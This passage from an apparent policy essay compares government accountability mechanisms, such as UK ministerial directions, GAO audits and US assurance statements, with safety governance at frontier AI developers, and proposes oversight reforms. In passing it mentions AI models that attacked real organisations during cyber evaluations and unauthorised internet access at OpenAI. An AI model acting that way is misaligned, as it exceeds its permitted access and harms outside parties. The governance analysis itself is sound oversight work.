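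Officials may also be reluctant to ask for directions. The government published none between 2011 and 2014, which could mean that ministers made no indefensible decisions or that officials did not like to challenge them. When an MP asked whether there had been any confidential directions since July 2024, the Treasury minister James Murray replied that the government does not publish that information (Murray (2026), in *Ministerial Powers*).

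Recent guidance may slightly discourage accounting officers from objecting to investments. HM Treasury's *DAO 03/25 Guidance on Government investment and strategic support* (2025) tells them to consider their duties on investments in the context of what ministers are trying to achieve. That is sensible if an investment has several aims, but it also gives a minister an argument against an official who doubts that the investment is worth its cost.

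### What a safety officer could ask for

Suppose Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer thinks nobody has shown that a new model's weapons filters cover all its traffic, but the chief executive wants to release the model. Under a British-style rule, the officer would write down which promise the release might break, what evidence is missing and what would settle the question. To go ahead anyway, the chief executive would have to sign an instruction giving their reasons.

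The officer would send both documents to the board the same day, and to an outside evaluator or regulator. The company would publish them soon afterwards, leaving out anything that could help an attacker. If the company had to keep a whole instruction secret, it should at least publish the number of secret instructions each year, which the British government won't do.

OpenAI could adopt such a rule fairly easily by requiring a signed instruction whenever the chief executive goes ahead against the Safety Advisory Group's advice.

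The British procedure has no waiting period. A developer would need one because, while a bad grant wastes money, a company can't recall a model's weights once someone has copied them. The developer could let the instruction take effect only after five working days, or when a board committee approves it. At OpenAI, this would give the Safety and Security Committee time to use its power to halt a release.

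A safety officer would need more job security too. A minister usually can't sack a permanent secretary for asking for a direction, although this protection has limits. In September 2022 a new chancellor removed the Treasury's permanent secretary, Tom Scholar, within days of taking office. Objecting would be less risky for the safety officer if only the independent directors could dismiss them.

Chief executives also have less authority than ministers to overrule such an objection. Patel answered to Parliament, and voters could remove her government. A chief executive answers to directors and shareholders, and most of the people a dangerous model might harm have no vote in the company. The case for publishing the objection is therefore even stronger at a private company.

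A listed developer's lawyers would dislike the procedure, because a signed instruction to ignore a safety objection would be strong evidence against the company in a lawsuit. They might encourage the two executives to settle the matter by phone instead, leaving no written record. To prevent this, the release system could require either the officer's approval or a signed instruction before releasing the model.

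The procedure could also become a formality. Because a direction frees whoever requests it from blame, a nervous officer might ask for one before every launch, and a busy chief executive might sign them all. The board should treat frequent directions as a sign that the framework is unrealistic or that the chief executive is ignoring it.

### Four decades of signed statements

GAO reviewed the American system of yearly statements four times between 1984 and 1989, and Steinhoff recounts the results. The first review found that the system had made a good start. In the second, agencies complained that assessing the vulnerability of thousands of operations had produced a lot of paper and little useful information. The third found that agencies had delayed some fixes for years. By 1989 some agencies' annual reports ran to several hundred pages, and GAO concluded that the system was "mired in extensive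 process and paperwork".

Managers had also found and fixed thousands of problems, mostly relatively simple ones at lower levels, where they could act themselves. Many of the serious and complex weaknesses remained largely unchanged. This partly supports line ownership, since the system worked best where the people who found a fault could also repair it. It also suggests a limit, because the head of a training run can't fix a weakness that involves several departments.

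OMB has repeatedly tried to make the process part of management again. In *Circular No. A-123* (1995), it told agencies that they did not need a separate control process, particularly one that existed only to satisfy the Act's reporting rules. Government Executive warned in *Reviving Management Controls* (1996) that top managers in some agencies could not rely on the process to reveal serious problems before a scandal or crisis.

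In 2016 David Mader, the OMB controller responsible for federal financial management, blamed his own profession, the finance chiefs, for embracing A-123 so firmly that everyone else thought it was about financial controls (Federal News Network). He wanted staff in programme offices to understand that the requirements applied to them. If a safety team takes over a framework completely, training managers may likewise assume that it doesn't apply to them.

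In June 2018, OMB's *Management of Reporting and Data Integrity Risk* aimed to reduce burdens on agencies by "shifting away from compliance activities". That month, OMB's *Requirements for Payment Integrity Improvement* added that rules on improper payments should be more than a compliance exercise. *Necessary Not Sufficient*, a commentary on fraud policy in govintegrity, still criticizes finance offices for having historically run A-123 as a compliance exercise.

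OMB has alternated between strict and flexible rules. It began in 1982 with a seven-step assessment, relaxed the requirements in 1995, tightened those for financial reporting in 2004 and loosened them again in 2018. Neither approach seems to have prevented paper compliance, so a frontier developer probably can't prevent it just by finding the right level of detail for its rules.

### Weaknesses that outlast the signatures

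The Department of Defense, which accounts for almost half of federal discretionary spending, is the most striking example of a well-known weakness that remains unfixed. GAO put the department's financial management on its high-risk list in 1995, and it is still there. The department's auditors reported 28 material weaknesses in 2024, and GAO testified in 2026 that the department could not get a clean audit opinion, meaning an auditor's conclusion that its accounts are reliable.

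This is also one of the main reasons GAO can't give an opinion on the accounts of the US government as a whole. In 2006 GAO reported that material weaknesses had helped prevent an opinion for the ninth year in a row. Twenty years later the problem remains, although Congress has heard about these failures every year. An agency can comply with the 1982 Act by reporting the same weakness again, as long as it also reports a plan to fix it.

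Improper payments, such as benefits paid to people who don't qualify, have been almost as persistent. GAO's *Agency Actions Needed to Help Save Taxpayer Dollars* (2026) found that seven agencies had programmes with estimated improper payment rates of at least 10 per cent for two or more consecutive years between 2021 and 2024. Agencies reported more than $45 billion of improper payments in 2004, according to Steinhoff, and GAO's figure for 2024 was about $162 billion. Government spending roughly tripled over those 20 years, so improper payments rose only slightly as a share of spending, from about 2 per cent to 2.4 per cent. These figures do not suggest a great improvement, although agencies now cover different programmes in their estimates, so the true rate may have moved either way.

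Every year since 1988-89, Britain's National Audit Office has attached a formal reservation to the accounts of the department that pays welfare benefits, because of fraud and error. In 2023-24 the department overpaid an estimated £9.7 billion. Its accounting officer signed the accounts each year and regularly had to explain the losses to MPs.

Some of this may be unavoidable. A welfare department has to pay millions of people whose circumstances keep changing, and a system that eliminated every overpayment would probably deny money to many people who needed it. The Pentagon's accounts are more clearly a management problem. The Marine Corps, which is part of the same department, earned a clean audit opinion for 2023, so passing an audit is possible.

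Outside audits do lead to changes. By March 2025, Congress and agencies had fully carried out 1,460 of the 2,049 proposals (71 per cent) that GAO had made in its yearly reports since 2011, according to GAO's *2025 Annual Report* (2025). GAO is measuring its own success, and agencies find simple proposals easier to carry out. Still, GAO keeps a public record of which proposals have been carried out and which remain open.

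These figures show that officials can sign accurate statements about a weakness for decades without anyone fixing it. They don't show how agencies would have performed without the signatures and audits.

### Audit by right

GAO and the NAO choose what to examine without needing an invitation, and the organisation under audit can't hire a friendlier auditor. GAO also sends agencies a draft and usually prints their comments in the final report, so readers can see both sides. METR, in contrast, needed OpenAI's approval for its summary of the GPT-5.6 Sol tests. The NAO's practice is less strict than GAO's because the NAO normally agrees the facts with a department before publishing, which may give the department some influence over the wording.

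A legal right to audit still depends on the government's willingness to respect it. In his letter introducing the new A-123, OMB's director, Russell Vought, complained that earlier versions had "overly deferred" to outside bodies such as GAO, whose views do not bind the executive. Nextgov/FCW's *Vought takes aim at GAO in new guidance* (2026) notes that the 1982 Act requires agencies' controls to meet standards set by the head of GAO. The previous September, Vought had said that GAO should not exist. After GAO found that an agency had unlawfully withheld funds, the White House said it would cooperate only when doing so did not "unduly burden" the president's agenda.

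Inspectors general are also vulnerable to dismissal. President Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025 without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. In September, a federal judge ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate anyone. The president was able to remove them even though their formal protection was much stronger than anything Anthropic or OpenAI gives a safety officer.

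Outside auditors cannot examine everything, and those who mostly review finances may never read an aircraft's safety case. The Nimrod and *Columbia* accidents both happened in government bodies that already had outside auditors.

### When private companies are easier to hold to account

Public ownership can make the law harder to enforce. The political scientists David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro tested this in 2016 by comparing public and private organisations that had to obey the same US laws on clean air and safe drinking water. The public ones broke the laws significantly more often and were less likely to face penalties.

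A fine from one part of government to another mostly moves public money around, and a city can't easily close its only water supplier. Public managers can also appeal to politicians for lenient treatment. The study comes closer to a fair comparison than the audit reports do, because both groups faced the same rules. But those rules came with measurable limits and public inspectors. Frontier developers still write most of their own thresholds, so the finding doesn't mean these developers are more accountable than a government body today.

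Companies are also easier to sue than government agencies. California sued OpenAI about four months after the attack on Hugging Face and asked for changes as well as money. Federal law often prevents people from suing a US agency over harm caused by a policy judgement. A government AI laboratory that released a dangerous model might therefore face fewer lawsuits than a private one.

Developers can also act faster. Anthropic halted its external cyber evaluations within weeks of finding that its models had attacked real organisations. An agency might need new money from Congress, new contracts or a new rule before it could change its practices. But speed also makes it easier for executives to relax a safeguard. Anthropic revised its scaling policy repeatedly in 2026, while changing the 1982 Act would take a vote in Congress.

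Investors and customers are a less dependable check on developers. A business that loses trust in a developer can switch to another, while few people can switch tax offices. But customers mostly notice whether a product works, and they can't see whether the company kept its monitoring on during training. Anthropic's founders also have enough votes to withstand a shareholder revolt.

The biggest problem in comparing agencies with developers is that evidence of their failures comes from different sources. Most of what the public knows about developers' failures in 2026 came from the developers themselves, while an agency's auditors publish its failures every year, whether or not the agency agrees. Agencies will therefore usually look worse in a comparison of known failures, even if their controls are no weaker.

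The table gives the usual position in December 2026.

| | US federal agency | UK government department | Frontier developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who signs | The agency head, every year | The accounting officer, every year | Nobody is required to sign for safety controls; executives approve some risk reports |
| To whom they answer | The President and Congress | Parliament, through the Public Accounts Committee | The board, and sometimes shareholders, regulators and courts |
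| What auditors may see | Most records, by legal right | Most records, by legal right | What the contract allows, until Illinois's audits begin in 2028 |
| What the public sees | The assurance statement, material weaknesses and most GAO reports | Accounts, governance statement, NAO reports and most ministerial directions | The framework, summaries of risk and whatever else the company discloses |
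| Sanctions | Hearings, budget cuts and poor appraisals; the 1982 Act has no penalty | Public criticism; dismissal is rare | Fines, lawsuits and lost business |
| Who can stop the work | The agency head, the President, Congress through funding, or a court | The minister, the Treasury for some spending, or a court | The chief executive, the board or a court; at OpenAI, also a board committee |

### What could transfer without public ownership

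A private developer could adopt much of this on its own. Nonfederal bodies such as non-profits may already use the Green Book (AICPA & CIMA), but a developer that copied it would gain little beyond COSO's framework. Adopting the specific duties that governments attach to the principles the two frameworks share would be more useful.

The easiest government practice to copy is the Treasury's rule against gaps. A developer could promise never to leave a post responsible for an important safeguard vacant. It could also offer executives a choice of three statements, as the American system does, so that an executive who knows a control has failed can sign one truthfully. The developer would then have to name the person repairing the control and give a date, as an agency does.

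The inspector general's seven-day letter would suit a company where bad news is slow to reach the board. A head of internal audit or an embedded evaluator could write to the chief executive about a serious problem, and the chief executive would have a week to pass the letter to the board. If someone had written such a letter about the unauthorised internet access at OpenAI in late May, the directors would have had it by early June, more than a month before the attack on Hugging Face. The rule works only if somebody recognises the problem as serious, which OpenAI's on-call staff did not do in June.

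Evaluators could also follow GAO's example by printing the developer's objections beside their findings, redacting only real secrets, and by keeping a public list of recommendations that stay open until the evaluators have checked the fix themselves. In its work with Anthropic, METR has enough freedom to publish that it could probably start doing this now.

The Treasury's power to approve some spending in advance is another useful model. British departments need its consent for spending that is "novel, contentious or repercussive", and in April HM Treasury's *DAO 02/26 letter* (2026) gave new guidance on interpreting that phrase. Under a similar rule, a developer would need consent from a board committee or a regulator for unusual decisions, but not for routine launches. Unusual decisions could include the first release of a model past a Critical threshold or a change to the threshold itself.

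A law could give auditors the right to see a developer's safety records and let a regulator choose or approve the auditor. A company's own policy can't create that right, because the company can withdraw any access it grants. Illinois's audits could become a version of this legal audit if officials define the auditor's access broadly.

Legislators can question a company's executives even if the government doesn't own the company. Congress can already summon a chief executive, but it tends to do so after a scandal, when witnesses bring lawyers. The Public Accounts Committee questions officials routinely, often about failures that were never front-page news. A legislative committee could hold a similar hearing every year on each large developer's safety report, with an independent auditor present and the person who approved the report answering the questions.
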